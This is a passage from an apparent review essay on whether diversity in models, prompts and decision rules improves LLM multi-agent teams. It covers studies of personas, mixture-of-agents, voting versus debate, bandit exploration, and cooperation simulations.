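Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found more benefit from personas in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They tested teams of up to 16 agents built from three small models on seven benchmarks. With voting, personas barely helped teams made of copies of a single model, raising their best average score from 65.5% to 66.0%. In teams that mixed the three models, personas raised the best score from 71.5% to 76.9%. I'm not sure why these results differ so much from those of Ferreira and colleagues.

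A prompt can also add variety mostly in the wording. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, one measure of variety more than tripled, but the effective number of different ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0. That increase could easily be due to chance.

Prompts seem more promising when they change what an agent does. For example, He and colleagues told copies of a model to start their grid search at random.

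### Different models

Results for teams of different models depend heavily on what they are compared with. In the *mixture-of-agents* method, several models write answers and another model combines them. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that combining answers from different models consistently gave better results than combining repeated answers from one model.

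Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, found that combining several answers from the best model can work better than combining answers from different models. On a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers an answer to a reference answer, combining six answers from the strongest of six models scored 65.7, while mixing all six models scored 59.1. The strongest model scored 53.1 alone and the others scored between 25.4 and 43.9, so the mix included much weaker answers. Li and colleagues also built a task that should have favoured mixing, because each of three models was best at one part of it. Only two mixes beat combining answers from a single model, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

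Suppose the best model is right 80% of the time and all its copies make the same mistakes. A majority vote among three copies is then also right 80% of the time. Three different models with independent errors are right 84% of the time by majority vote if each is right 75% of the time, but only 78% if each is right 70% of the time. The different models must each be right about 71% of the time to match the copies, and more often if their errors are correlated. In practice, repeated answers from one model differ somewhat, which makes the copies harder to beat.

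Yang and colleagues found that two agents with different models and personas scored 67.7%, compared with 65.3% for 16 identical agents. However, the 65.3% is an average over teams built from each of the three models, so the comparison doesn't show that the mixed pair would beat 16 copies of the best model.

Ferreira and colleagues compared two ways for a team of models to combine its answers. They had 80 teams of three different models debate for three rounds, and they also took a majority vote over nine separate answers from the same models. Voting was about one percentage point more accurate, at 89.4% compared with 88.4% for debate. A team's accuracy depended on how good its members were, and variety had no clear benefit of its own. Across the study, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process) as voting.

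*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) separates the effect of ability from that of variety, using teams of three picked from 11 models of similar size. Random teams averaged 71.9% on seven benchmarks. Choosing models for individual accuracy raised the average by 2.8 points to 74.7%, and choosing them also for making different mistakes added another 0.8 points, bringing it to 75.5%. On similar questions, variety probably helps about this much, less than choosing good models does.

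Cost can be another reason to mix models. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a team in which a larger model checked the work of two smaller ones performed almost as well as a team of three larger models and cost 41.8% less.

### Different decision rules

Using different models doesn't guarantee different decision rules. Two models from different companies may both repeat whatever worked last, while copies of one model could follow separate rules if instructed to. The team studies above varied prompts, temperatures and models, but none assigned some agents to repeat the best, others to choose at random and the rest to copy the majority.

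Older, hand-written programs do offer a test of varied rules. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 programs from competitions held around 2000. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. The table shows how a few players did against this population.

| Player | Average points per match | Average loss to its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
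| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| Random choice | 0 | 9 |
| Chinchilla, an early language model | 201 | 46 |
| Greenberg, the best program | 288 | 4 |

Random choice is almost impossible to exploit, but it never takes advantage of other players' mistakes. Greenberg, the strongest player, is hard to exploit and also takes advantage of mistakes. It extends an earlier program that keeps many ways of predicting its opponent, including random guessing, and plays whichever strategy would have done best so far. This applies repeat-the-best to a collection of rules inside a single agent, much like Arthur's forecasters in the El Farol problem.

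Language models may not explore well without help. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on simple bandit problems. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when the prompt included a summary of its past results and asked it to reason step by step. In most other set-ups, the models either soon stopped choosing the best option, as a greedy agent can, or kept spreading their choices almost evenly across the options. These models are several generations old, so current ones may do much better.

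### Learning from agents that aren't experts

Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, designed a bandit learner that sees what other agents choose but not what they earn. This is the same information that imitate-the-popular uses. The learner avoids herding by checking others' choices against its own experience. For each agent it watches, it gives every option a weight:

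weight = (its own estimate of the chance that the option is best) × (how often the other agent picks it)^(1/c).

The exponent 1/c works like the conformity exponent θ and is always above 1, because c is between 0 and 1. The learner adds up the weights for each agent, including itself, and follows the one with the highest total.

Suppose c = 0.5 and the learner thinks there is a 60% chance that A is best. An agent that picks A 90% of the time gets a total of 0.49, one that picks B 90% of the time gets 0.33, and one that picks at random gets 0.25. The learner's own total is 0.28, so it follows the first agent. Once it is 95% sure of A, its own total is 0.86 and the first agent's is 0.77, so it relies on itself. With no experience, the learner would rate the first two agents equally, but a little experience is enough for it to choose which one to copy.

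In simulations with ten options, this learner had less regret than a strong learner working alone, even when it watched a weaker learner. It soon ignored agents that chose at random or always picked the worst option. An older method that relies more on other agents tended to do better when the other agent always picked the best option, but did badly without such an agent.

The payoffs never changed, and only one agent in each simulation learned from the others. The simulations therefore don't show what would happen if every agent used this method. There might then be too little independent learning to copy.

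### Exploration among agents that communicate

In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how much random choice helps a population of 2,500 simulated agents cooperate. Each agent could signal to a neighbour before deciding whether to give up some of its own payoff to provide the neighbour with a larger benefit. When updating its strategy, an agent chose one of eight strategies at random with probability μ, and otherwise used payoff-based imitation of a randomly chosen neighbour.

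When agents had about four neighbours each, cooperation peaked at a μ of around 0.001, or about 2.5 random choices per round in the whole population. At a hundredth of that rate, a population of defectors could stay stuck for the whole simulation. At much higher rates, random changes broke up groups of cooperators before they could spread.

The benefit of exploration depended on the network. When anyone could meet anyone else, exploration hardly helped. In networks with a few very well-connected agents, cooperation was already high and exploration reduced it. The benefit also disappeared when cooperating or using complex strategies lowered an agent's payoff too much. Every agent had the same exploration rate, so the simulations don't test whether a few dedicated explorers would do better than a population in which everyone explores occasionally.
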